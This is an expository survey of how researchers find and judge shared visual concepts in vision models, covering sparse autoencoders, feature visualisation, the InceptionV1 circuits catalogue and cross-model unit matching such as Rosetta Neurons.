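# Universal concepts in vision models: from colours and textures to parts and objects, and how their coherence is judged

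## What a shared visual concept is and what is asked of it

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and produces an output such as a class name, a match with a caption, or a list of numbers for other programs to use. Training adjusts millions of weights until the outputs are good, without an engineer specifying what a dog looks like, so researchers have to search the trained network for the visual categories it uses to produce them. They call these categories concepts. Each concept is a visual property or thing, such as "yellow" or "dog face", that some part of the model appears to detect. Many concepts turn up in more than one model, even where the models differ in design, training data and purpose. A concept's universality is the degree to which it recurs across a set of models.

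*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains a single dictionary of concepts on three models at once, DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer that classifies photographs. One shared concept responds to dogs' faces, though not to the eyes, in all three models. Another responds to curves, more strongly in DINOv2 than in the other two, especially when the curves are large.

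What such an entry represents is unclear. People chose the name "dog face" by looking at highlighted images, and the missing eyes suggest that a narrower description, such as a muzzle or a kind of fur, might fit better. The three models may agree because of something about photographs of the world, or because of the method used to find the agreement. Even if a detector exists in all three networks, it may not affect what any of them does. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some knowledge of what researchers measure inside a model.

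### How an image becomes activations

Most of the models in recent studies are vision transformers (ViTs). In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, directly to pieces of images. The model first cuts the image into small square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear map then turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, which is 768 numbers long in the medium-sized models that appear most often below.

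Twelve blocks rewrite these vectors in sequence. In each block, an attention step mixes in information from other patches, and then a small feedforward network processes each patch separately. After a few blocks, the vector for a patch showing a dog's nose can also carry information about the ears or the lawn behind the dog. Each of the 768 positions in the vector is a unit, and the number it holds for a given patch is its activation. One layer therefore produces 196 × 768 activations for each image.

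The older convolutional networks, such as ResNet50, slide small filters across the image. A unit in these networks is a channel, which is the response of one filter at every position. Each response in an early channel depends on only a small area of the image, whereas attention in a ViT can draw on the whole image from the first block.

Four ViTs recur throughout the literature, and their training differs a good deal.

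- The supervised ViT learned from photographs with human class labels, and training pushed it towards naming the right class.
- CLIP, the subject of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million image-text pairs to pick out, among the captions in a batch, the one that belongs to each image.
- SigLIP also learned from images and captions, but the loss that Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* poses a separate yes-or-no question for every pair, so that it needs no comparison across the whole batch.
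- DINOv2, which Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) describe in *DINOv2*, had neither labels nor captions: a student network learned to match a teacher network's output on different crops of the same image, and to predict the teacher's output for patches that the student could not see.

DINOv2 learned without labels or captions, so its dog-face detector cannot come from the word "dog". But all four models learned from very large collections of photographs, and similar pictures may be enough to produce similar detectors.

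### Why researchers look for directions

The simplest way to find a concept is to take one unit, collect the images that activate it most, and see what they have in common. This often works, but not for every unit. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled the units of several ViTs and found 19 units labelled "green" in the first block of the supervised model alone. But they also cite an earlier user study in which about 20 to 30% of units had no simple label.

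One common reason that no single name fits a unit is that it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. For example, a unit might fire for both striped fabric and bird beaks. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents far more concepts than it has units, so each unit takes part in many concepts. A layer with 768 units has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but if the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fits grows exponentially with the number of units. This works only if few concepts are present in any one patch, because otherwise the overlaps would add up and blur the signal.

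*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons for looking beyond single units. The choice of units as axes is arbitrary, and equating concepts with units assumes that there are no more concepts than units. So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed set of weights over all the units, and a concept's strength in a patch is how far the patch's vector extends along the concept's direction.

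This search assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In Fel and colleagues' version, each activation vector is a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary. The dictionary has many more directions than there are units, the directions are nearly at right angles to one another, and only a few have non-zero weights for any given vector.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary from a model's activations. The version most common in this literature, the TopK SAE, comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who developed it for language models. Write *a* for the activation vector of one patch, *b* for a learned offset, *W* for the encoder's weights and *d*₁ to *d*ₘ for the directions in the dictionary. Then

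z = TopK(W(a − b))

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

loss = ‖a − â‖²

The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score. The TopK step keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the code *z*. The decoder multiplies each direction by its score in *z*, sums the results and adds the offset back. The loss is the squared distance between this reconstruction and the original. Training adjusts the weights, the directions and the offset to reduce the loss over millions of patches. Each entry of the code is called a latent and is a candidate detector of one concept.

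Suppose, as a toy example, that a layer has only three units and the SAE has four latents, with K = 2. A patch of a yellowish dog's face has the activation vector (4.4, 4.7, 4.0), and the offset is (1, 1, 1), so the encoder's input is the difference, (3.4, 3.7, 3.0). Suppose also that the encoder's weights equal the dictionary directions, as they do when Gao and colleagues start training. Each latent's score is then the sum of the products of matching numbers in the difference and the latent's direction. For the first latent, whose direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the score is 3.4 × 0.6 + 3.7 × 0.8 = 5.

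| Latent | Direction | Score | Code after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.00 | 5 |
| "curve" | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| "dog face" | (0, 0, 1) | 3.00 | 3 |
| "grass" | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 0.18 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 1) = (4, 5, 4). It differs from the original by 0.4, −0.3 and 0, for a loss of 0.25. With K = 1, the dog face would drop out and the loss would rise to 9.25. With K = 3, the loss would fall to zero, but the description would be longer. The first unit in this example is polysemantic because both "yellow" and "curve" raise its activation, so anyone sorting images by that unit alone would get a mixture of the two. The SAE has only four numbered directions, and a person or another program has to supply the names in the table.

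Real dictionaries are much larger. Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 directions on DINOv2's activations, which are vectors of 768 numbers. With eight active latents per patch, it accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations. Thasarathan and colleagues used 6,144 directions and replaced the squared error with absolute differences because they found the resulting concepts easier to interpret. Before TopK, researchers usually kept an SAE's codes short by adding a penalty on the size of the latents to the loss. This also shrank activations that should have stayed large, and controlling the number of active latents required careful tuning. Some latents also stop firing altogether during training. Gao and colleagues found that this happened to up to 90% of latents without countermeasures, and to 7% in their largest SAE with them.

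None of this guarantees that a latent corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, without finding any structure. More generally, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular directions and short codes are at most necessary, not sufficient, for human-understandable concepts.

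Some latents do not reappear even when an SAE is retrained on the same activations. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five SAEs from different random starting points on the same activations of SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP. The average similarity between matched directions was only 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the 512 most heavily used of the 4,096 latents, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation, it was 0.92. A claim that models share a rarely used latent is therefore doubtful until the latent has at least reappeared in a second SAE trained on the same model.

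Directions may also be the wrong way to represent concepts. After studying their DINOv2 dictionary, Fel and colleagues proposed that a patch's vector is better described by how close it is to a few landmarks, such as rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. Concepts would then be bounded regions around these landmarks. Fel and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and most work on shared concepts still represents them as directions.

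### Level of abstraction and layer depth

The concepts that researchers report can be roughly ordered by abstraction. The least abstract are colours, such as yellow and blue, and textures, such as wood, shell and tiling. Next come simple shapes (curves, crosses), then parts of things (a snout, an animal's haunch, a bolt), then whole objects such as keypads, and finally groupings and settings, such as the faces of several animals together or an auditorium. All these examples come from the shared dictionary of Thasarathan and colleagues, who took activations from each model's final layer.

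On average, networks follow the standard account and move from simple properties to complex ones, so it may seem odd that yellow appears in a final layer. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled units in all twelve blocks of a supervised ViT, DINOv2, CLIP and a masked autoencoder (a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images). Colour was the largest category in the first block of every model and had almost vanished by the last, where objects, animals and plants dominated.

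A layer's depth does not determine how abstract its concepts are. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) extracted 10,000 directions from the penultimate layer of a ResNet50 and found detectors for the colours of sky and sea among them. Each block of a ResNet adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so a colour signal from an early block can travel along these residual connections to the end of the network with little change. ViTs also have residual connections.

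The two findings are compatible because Dorszewski and colleagues gave each unit one label and discarded the labels with below-average scores in each layer. A colour that many late units carry weakly would not appear in such a count, but an SAE could still recover it as a direction. Finding no colour units in the last block is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer represents colour.

A concept's abstraction also differs from its difficulty. The 2024 study ranked directions by how early in the network a simple linear readout could recover them. Watermarks were easy, although they consist of text. Curves were among the hard ones, along with ears, whiskers and insect legs, although a person would probably call a curve one of the most elementary shapes.

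### Four requirements

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) thought it was hard to define "concept" precisely, so in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* they instead listed properties that a concept should have. They did not claim that the list was complete, but later work has largely kept to it.

A concept is **meaningful** if each example of it means something on its own and different people associate similar meanings with it. A piece of an image showing a wheel meets this requirement, unlike a single pixel.

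**Coherency**, or coherence, means that a concept's examples look similar to one another and different from the examples of other concepts. For instance, all examples of "black and white striped" have black and white stripes.

**Importance.** A concept is important for a class if the model cannot correctly predict that class without it. This definition applies only to classifiers. For models without classes, such as DINOv2, researchers often measure how much a latent contributes to reconstructing the activations. A latent can score high on one measure and low on the other.

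Work on shared concepts adds a fourth requirement, **universality**. A concept is universal only relative to a stated set of models, as Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which compares 162 models. The dog-face entry recurs in three models, but all three are transformers, so this alone does not show that a convolutional network has it.

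A concept can meet some of the four without meeting the others, so evidence for one does not count as evidence for the rest. Asphalt appears in nearly every photograph of a police van, and patches of it look alike, so it makes a coherent and easily named concept. Yet when Ghorbani and colleagues examined an image classifier, they found that asphalt did not matter for recognising police vans, while the lettering on the van did. The most important concept can also differ from the one a person would choose. For "basketball", it was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball.

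A shared concept may have no name. For example, a latent might fire in every model on patches where brightness falls off in a particular way towards the edge of the picture, and viewers might each describe it differently or be unable to describe it. Such cases seem to exist but to be rare. Mahner and colleagues broke each model's representation down into 50 dimensions and asked people what the top images for a sample of these dimensions had in common. Raters found neither a common meaning nor a common look in 4% of the most universal dimensions, compared with 78% of the least universal. In this decomposition, then, universality was associated with meaningfulness, but the correlation between a dimension's universality and its importance, measured as its contribution to the model's similarity structure, was close to zero. Thasarathan and colleagues, using three models and different measures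 of universality and importance, found a clearly positive correlation.

A concept can be important to a model's predictions yet look incoherent to judges who see only the patches where it is active. Suppose a latent fires on jersey fabric, polished floorboards and the digits of a scoreboard, and that removing it makes a classifier miss most basketball games. The patches would seem unrelated if they were cut out and laid side by side, but a viewer shown the full photographs would say "basketball" at once. Fel and colleagues found something similar in DINOv2, where classification relies on "Elsewhere" concepts, which fire across an image except on the object in question. The active patches might show grass in one picture and a sofa in the next, so judges can see the pattern only if they can also see where the latent is inactive.

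## Inspecting what individual units respond to, from edges to objects

Researchers who inspect a single unit either search a dataset for images that excite it or synthesise them.

### Found images and synthesised images

To find what a unit responds to, a researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network and ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit. The first ten or twenty are the unit's top-activating images. Because these are real photographs, they show things that occur together in the world, and it can be unclear which of those things the unit responds to. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives the example of a unit whose images show planes in the sky. The unit may detect planes in general or only planes against sky.

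Synthesis, also called activation maximisation or feature visualisation, can help to separate the two. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start with an image *x* of random noise. They compute how the unit's activation *f*(*x*) would change with each pixel, nudge all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat:

x ← x + η∇f(x)

Here η is a small step size. If sky appears in the result, it is there because it raised the activation.

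Without further constraints, this procedure produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Researchers therefore penalise fine-grained patterns, or shift and rotate the image slightly before each step to favour patterns that still excite the unit after these changes. Some use a generative model trained on real pictures. The results look more natural, but a strong constraint makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the constraint.

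A single synthesised image can also suggest the wrong concept. The image for one unit in InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, showed eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then synthesised several images together, optimising them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly detected fur texture. The photographs that activated it most supported this interpretation, and included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. For another unit, the same procedure produced cats, foxes and cars, a clear case of polysemanticity.

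### What it takes to call a unit a curve detector

InceptionV1 learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. It became the main subject of the Circuits project, a series of articles that began with Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. They offered seven arguments that certain units detect curves:

- Synthesised images for these units show curves.
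- So do the photographs that excite them strongly.
- The units respond to artificial curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When a photograph rotates, one unit falls silent and the unit for the next orientation takes over.
- The weights leading into the units amount to a readable procedure for detecting curves.
- Later units use their output to build circles and spirals.
- Weights that the researchers set by hand, following that procedure, behave much like the originals.

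Only the first two are inspection in the narrow sense. The others are experiments on a hypothesis that inspection suggested.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) found that one of these units responds to curves in a particular orientation. Many of its top images showed clocks, so those images alone could have suggested a clock detector. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, drawn from the whole range of activations, without seeing the activations. Strong activations went with clear curves in the right orientation, and weaker ones with curves that were too flat or slightly turned. The researchers also drew their own curves, some of which raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness had little effect on the activation.

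The evidence for weak responses is less clear. The unit fired in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images that produced weak responses. When the researchers weighted each response by its strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. This is plausible, since Cammarata had begun to see afterimages from looking at so many curves, and a visualisation of what had driven the unit revealed subtle curves in many of the disputed images. But the researchers made that visualisation by exciting units in the previous layer, including earlier curve detectors, so it might show curves where a person would see none.

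### The catalogue of InceptionV1

Few units have been studied this closely. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues' *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) sorts the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families, using both types of image and the weights between layers. The table lists typical members, and its last row adds examples from other articles on the same network.

| Layer | What the units appear to detect |
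|---|---|
| 1 | Contrasts between colours; edges at a particular angle and position |
| 2 | Edges at a particular angle, whichever side is darker and with some freedom of position |
| 3 | Lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| 4 | Curves, triangles, small circles and eyes, absence of colour, high-low frequency boundaries |
| 5 | Larger curves, spirals, object boundaries, parted fur, small heads |
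| Later | Dog heads seen from any side, cars, balls, the rims of cups |

High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) counts fifteen in the fourth layer, and the next layer uses them mainly to find object boundaries. The researchers had not expected these detectors, so their discovery shows that inspection can reveal concepts nobody was looking for. This is an advantage over any method that starts from a list of named concepts.

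Over several layers, InceptionV1 has separate units for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and each group suppresses the other. Later units combine the two and respond to heads facing either way. In the same network, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars from wheels below and windows above, but in the next layer the car signal spreads over several units that mainly detect dogs, an example of superposition. The images that activate those units most strongly would probably show only dogs.

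The catalogue is more tentative than the table suggests. The *Overview* describes its families as ad hoc and some as mere conveniences, and many units got only a few minutes' attention. The fifth layer contains both early head detectors and simple colour detectors, and some of its units respond to animal parts and so many other things that they have no good description. Naming even a well-studied unit can require judgement. One unit just after the fifth layer looked like a curve detector with odd secondary responses until photographs showed that it fired for the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles, and they use it to illustrate how subjective such names can be.

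### The original universality claim

*Zoom In* also claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Here, a feature is a unit or direction that detects something, and a circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal.

That evidence consisted of two low-level features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The article shows both in four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reports a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3 and in networks trained on the scene collection Places365 instead of ImageNet. All of these are convolutional networks. The comparison did not include dog heads or other high-level concepts.

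The later article on high-low frequency detectors strengthened the case for that one feature. It found counterparts in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, and possible ones in an AlexNet trained on Places. In three networks besides InceptionV1, the incoming weights also had the same structure, with one component for fine detail on one side and another for smooth areas on the other. This shared structure is better evidence than similar pictures because, as Olah and colleagues point out, a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector could respond to much the same photographs and still be different features.

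### Curve detectors that inspection missed

The Circuits researchers also described the curve detectors as a family that covers every orientation. But when Cammarata and colleagues plotted the responses of the fifth-layer units, they found two large gaps in the orientations covered. They thought "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two different orientations, helped to fill these gaps.

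Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same early layers and tested the resulting latents with artificial curves. Some latents matched known curve units, while others responded to orientations that no known unit covered. The network represented these curves as combinations of units, so they could not be found by inspecting units one at a time.

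One double curve unit split mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on active latents. As the penalty rose, the third latent's maximum activation fell and the other two's rose, which fits the suspicion. Gorton presents these results as examples rather than a systematic test, and they do not show how many other families have missing members. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists an overview of the whole network as future work.

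### Below the top of the range

Gorton drew photographs from ten equal intervals between zero and a latent's maximum activation, because the top images show only the strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect the top images account for in a ResNet50. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a unit most accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for about 31%.

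By these figures, each of the top fifteen images still had between eight and nine times the average effect, because together they make up only 0.03% of the set. But they are few, and the rest can look quite different. One unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A viewer who saw only the top images would have named the unit confidently without knowing that it also responded to these animals.

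La Rosa and colleagues divide a unit's activations into ranges and find the best description for each range in a dataset with labelled regions. The descriptions change from range to range, but lower ranges do not always reveal another concept. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), some ranges get nearly the same description in most units, often a mixture of colours and backgrounds such as "Sky OR Blue". These responses seem unspecialised and less important than the others.

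The images that produce a unit's lowest responses can also be informative. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, uses a network to predict their responses to 1.2 million photographs and examines the images that suppress each neuron as well as those that excite it. The images that excite a neuron would alone capture only half of the axis along which these neurons respond. Similarly, the strongest negative inputs for the InceptionV1 curve unit were curves turned the wrong way.

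Many researchers still examine only the images that activate a unit most strongly. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranks 50,000 images by how strongly they activate each unit. It gives the top 20, with heatmaps of where the unit responded, to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text. The VLM judges whether one visual feature explains all 20. This saves labour, but a unit like the one for snow and dogs could pass as monosemantic if its top 20 images showed only one of the two.

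### When synthesised images mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesised images show almost anything, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. In their more important test, they used an ordinary InceptionV1, where each unit in the last layer stands for a known class, and checked whether a synthesised image of a class activates the earlier layers as photographs of that class do.

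Geirhos and colleagues scored similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a synthetic cat was about as dissimilar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. They accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in low-level details, but the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

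A synthesised image approximates the input that activates a unit most, but two units can share that input and respond differently to every other one. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the inputs that produce them, does not guarantee better predictions of its other activations than guessing the midpoint between those two values, unless the unit is already known to have a very simple form. They therefore recommend synthesised images for exploring a network, not for confirming a claim about it.

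The experiment casts less doubt on the curve detectors than on most other units in the catalogue. It tested class units at the end of the network, not units in the fifth layer. Photographs, drawn curves and weights also each independently support the curve label, whereas a label someone gave a unit after looking at its pictures for a few minutes lacks this support.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) offers a partial reply. Its method starts from a photograph *x*₀ instead of noise and maximises

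f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where *h* gives the activations of an earlier layer and λ sets how closely the new image must stay to the photograph in that layer. On a similar check, the resulting images activated the network much as photographs of the same class did. On average they were even closer to those photographs than the photographs were to one another. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the penalty directly rewards natural activations in one layer. The method can also add things that the network never detected in the photograph. When the target was "school bus" and the starting point an iguana, the image acquired bus-like features, so *Feature Accentuation* adds a mask to show only the regions that mattered to the original response.

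*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For a unit inside the network, the reference images are patches that strongly excite it, so the result, like the top-activating images, shows only a narrow range of what the unit responds to. The method could also reproduce irrelevant background, such as the grass behind an animal. To prevent this, it weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit.

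Synthesised images remain useful for exploration. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used them to show that some directions meant to represent boats, cars and horses also captured water, roads and grass.

### From a hypothesis to a rate

Inspecting a unit yields a hypothesis about what it detects, and a good hypothesis makes testable predictions. For example, if a unit detects volcanoes, removing the volcano from a photograph should stop the unit from activating. *LINE* (2026) removed the volcano with an image-editing model, and the unit's activation fell to nearly zero.

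To measure how often a network's units detect nameable concepts, researchers would need to choose the units in advance, apply the same test to each and count the failures. The InceptionV1 catalogue was not compiled this way. It suggests that many kinds of detector exist, but it does not show what share of its 1,056 labels would pass the tests that the curve detectors passed.

To compare models, the Circuits researchers looked in other networks, such as AlexNet, for families of units they already knew from InceptionV1. This method can find counterparts, but it does not show how many of AlexNet's units have no counterpart in InceptionV1.

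The tools may also work better on some networks than on others. Görgün and colleagues asked CLIP to name the class in images produced by an earlier synthesis method, MACO. It was right for 12.9% of the images from a ResNet50, 3.9% for a large ViT with 16-pixel patches, and 17.5% for a similar ViT with 32-pixel patches. With their own method, the figures were 66.6%, 68.2% and 56.0%, which reverses the order of the two ViTs. Someone comparing these models by their synthesised images could therefore mistake a weakness of the method for a difference in what the models had learned.

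## Matching units and dimensions across separately trained models

Matching compares every unit of one trained model with every unit of another. Unlike a search for familiar detectors, it can find shared concepts that nobody was looking for, and it also counts the units that have no counterpart.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether different neural networks learn the same representations. Mahner and colleagues cite this study as evidence that networks trained from different random starting points differ in their intermediate representations. So two networks may fail to match even when their training differs only by chance.

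### Comparing two units

A unit's number within its layer means nothing outside its own network. Unit 200 in one model may have its counterpart at number 615 in another, perhaps several layers earlier and with activations ten times as large. The comparison therefore relies on how the two units respond to the same images. For a unit *u* in one model and a unit *v* in the other, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

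r(u, v) = (1/N) Σₜ [(uₜ − ū)/σᵤ] × [(vₜ − v̄)/σᵥ]

Here *t* runs over all N combinations of an image and a position in it, ū and v̄ are the units' average activations, and σᵤ and σᵥ are their standard deviations. The result is 1 if the two activations rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relation, whatever their scales. Including positions makes the test stricter, because a unit for dogs' faces and a unit for dogs' leads would fire on many of the same photographs but in different places.

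Every unit has a best match in the other model, even if that model lacks the unit's concept. Many researchers therefore keep only mutual matches, in which each unit ranks among the other's closest. This removes many accidental pairs but sets no minimum correlation, so two units can be each other's best match even when their correlation is fairly low.

### Rosetta Neurons

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to eight kinds of model in *Rosetta Neurons*. Five analyse images: a ResNet50 trained on class labels, a ResNet50 and a ViT trained with DINO (the label-free predecessor of DINOv2), a masked autoencoder, and CLIP's ResNet50. The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, are generators, which turn random numbers into images. The procedure has six steps.

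1. A generator produces 1,600 images, and the researchers record the activation map of each of its units, meaning the grid of activations over the positions in an image.
2. They run the same images through one of the other models and record the maps of all its units in all layers.
3. They enlarge the smaller of each two maps to the size of the larger and compute the correlation for every pair of units.
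4. They keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five nearest neighbours.
5. They repeat this for the remaining models and keep the generator units that have a partner in every one.
6. Several generator units may respond to the same thing, so they group those that are mutual neighbours of one another.

This typically left about 50 concepts for a given dataset and set of models. For the ImageNet class "tench", a fish often photographed in an angler's hands, the concepts included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, contour, shading and skin tone. The procedure didn't use a list of named concepts, so it could find things such as shading that an annotator might not have thought to mark. People still had to look at the maps to say what each group had in common.

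The generator can help identify the concept that matched units share. The researchers take a matched unit's activation map for an image and search for random inputs that make the generator's partner unit produce the same map. Repeating the search gives different images that share little except what the unit responds to. One group of units responded to a red hat, and the new images showed that the shared concept was the colour red.

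The same search provides some evidence that the matches hold beyond the images used to find them. A generator trained only on cats produced a cat in the pose of a photographed dog when all the matched units were used together. When Dravid and colleagues used a generator to reconstruct 5,000 ImageNet photographs, adding the matches from all five models raised a standard measure of pixel accuracy from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. The improvement is small, but accidental matches would be unlikely to produce it.

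The generator's central role also limits what the method can establish. A concept that the generator lacks can't enter the dictionary, however many of the other models have it. Each of the other models is matched to the generator, but two units that each correlate at 0.6 with the same generator unit may not correlate with each other at all. A dictionary has only about 50 concepts, while each model has thousands of units, so the existence of Rosetta Neurons doesn't show whether they are typical or rare.

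### More matches, but a smaller share

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, addresses that question. It compares image generators with models from three families: OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), DINOv2 and Pixio (masked autoencoders). The models have between about 80 million and 5 billion weights. The comparison covers only units in the feedforward networks of the transformer blocks, and two units now match only if each is the other's single nearest neighbour over 50,000 generated images.

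The number of matches *R* follows a power law in the number of units *x*:

R = c·xᵅ

The exponent α lies between about 0.5 and 0.7 for all the pairs of families, and the fit is very close. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matches, so the share of its units that match is only about 40% as large. Requiring a match in a third model lowers the counts and allowing more than one nearest neighbour raises them, but the trend is similar in both cases.

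Two null baselines test whether the method could produce this growth by itself. Dravid and colleagues first matched untrained networks and found few matches, with no systematic increase as the networks got larger. They then used trained networks but shuffled the image positions for one of the two models. Each unit kept its overall distribution of activations, but the two models' activations no longer came from the same places in the same images. The number of matches dropped to roughly 20 to 100, again with no trend. Trained models therefore match because they respond alike to the same input, although the second baseline shows that a few mutual best matches occur by chance.

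Using generated images instead of real photographs seems to matter little. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 can be compared on either kind, and generated images gave about 93% as many matches as photographs. The overlap between the two sets of matches was about 0.8, where 1 means the same pairs in both. The number of images matters more, since the set of matches between one generator and one OpenCLIP model settled only as the sample approached 50,000 images. The 2023 dictionaries were built from 1,600 images, so their exact contents are probably less certain than the existence of some shared units.

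In these comparisons, larger models also differ from smaller ones in how they were trained. Dravid and colleagues separated the effects of size and training only for language models, where they compared pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed. With the training data held fixed, the share of units with a match in the other network of the pair fell from 17% (517 of 3,072) in the smallest network to 5% (5,178 of 98,304) in the largest. Although these are text models, the results suggest that most units lack a one-to-one counterpart even when the design and data are the same.

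Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a capacity argument. Suppose that a network has more concepts to represent than it has units, and that the importance of the concept ranked *r* is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let *s*ᵣ be how cleanly a single unit isolates that concept, measured as the variance due to the concept divided by the variance due to everything else mixed into the unit. The network then divides a limited budget of isolation among its concepts so as to maximise

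Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where N is the number of units and κ a constant. Because of the logarithm, cleaning up a badly mixed concept is worth more than polishing one that is already clean. The best allocation is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks below a cutoff r₀, and 0 beyond it

The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β). A concept clean enough to dominate a unit in one model will also dominate a unit in another, so it will match. Lower-ranked concepts end up in mixtures that differ from model to model. If β were 2, four times as many units would give only twice as many matches.

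The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. But the argument assumes that importance follows a power law, so it shows how such growth could arise but isn't independent evidence for it. The argument also predicts that as models grow, matched units become cleaner and the others become more mixed. A VLM's judgements of the units' top images showed this pattern.

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is an exception because its matches do not increase steadily with size. Its training adds a constraint that keeps intermediate representations close to their statistics from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how concepts are spread over units. If so, counting single units could miss concepts that are present in DINOv3.

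### Matching the latents of separate autoencoders

If superposition spreads concepts over many units, the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should be easier to match across models than individual units. In *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) trained a separate TopK SAE on each layer of most of their 21 image and text encoders. They ran COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, through all the encoders and, for each latent in one model, looked for the most correlated latent in another.

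Cornet and colleagues' procedure is looser than the mutual matching of units in two respects. It runs in one direction, so several latents can have the same partner. It also uses one summary vector per image, because the models divide images into different patches and the text encoders have no patches. A latent for dogs' faces and a latent for dog leads could therefore match just because they occur in the same photographs. The procedure averages the best correlations, giving more weight to latents with a larger total activation.

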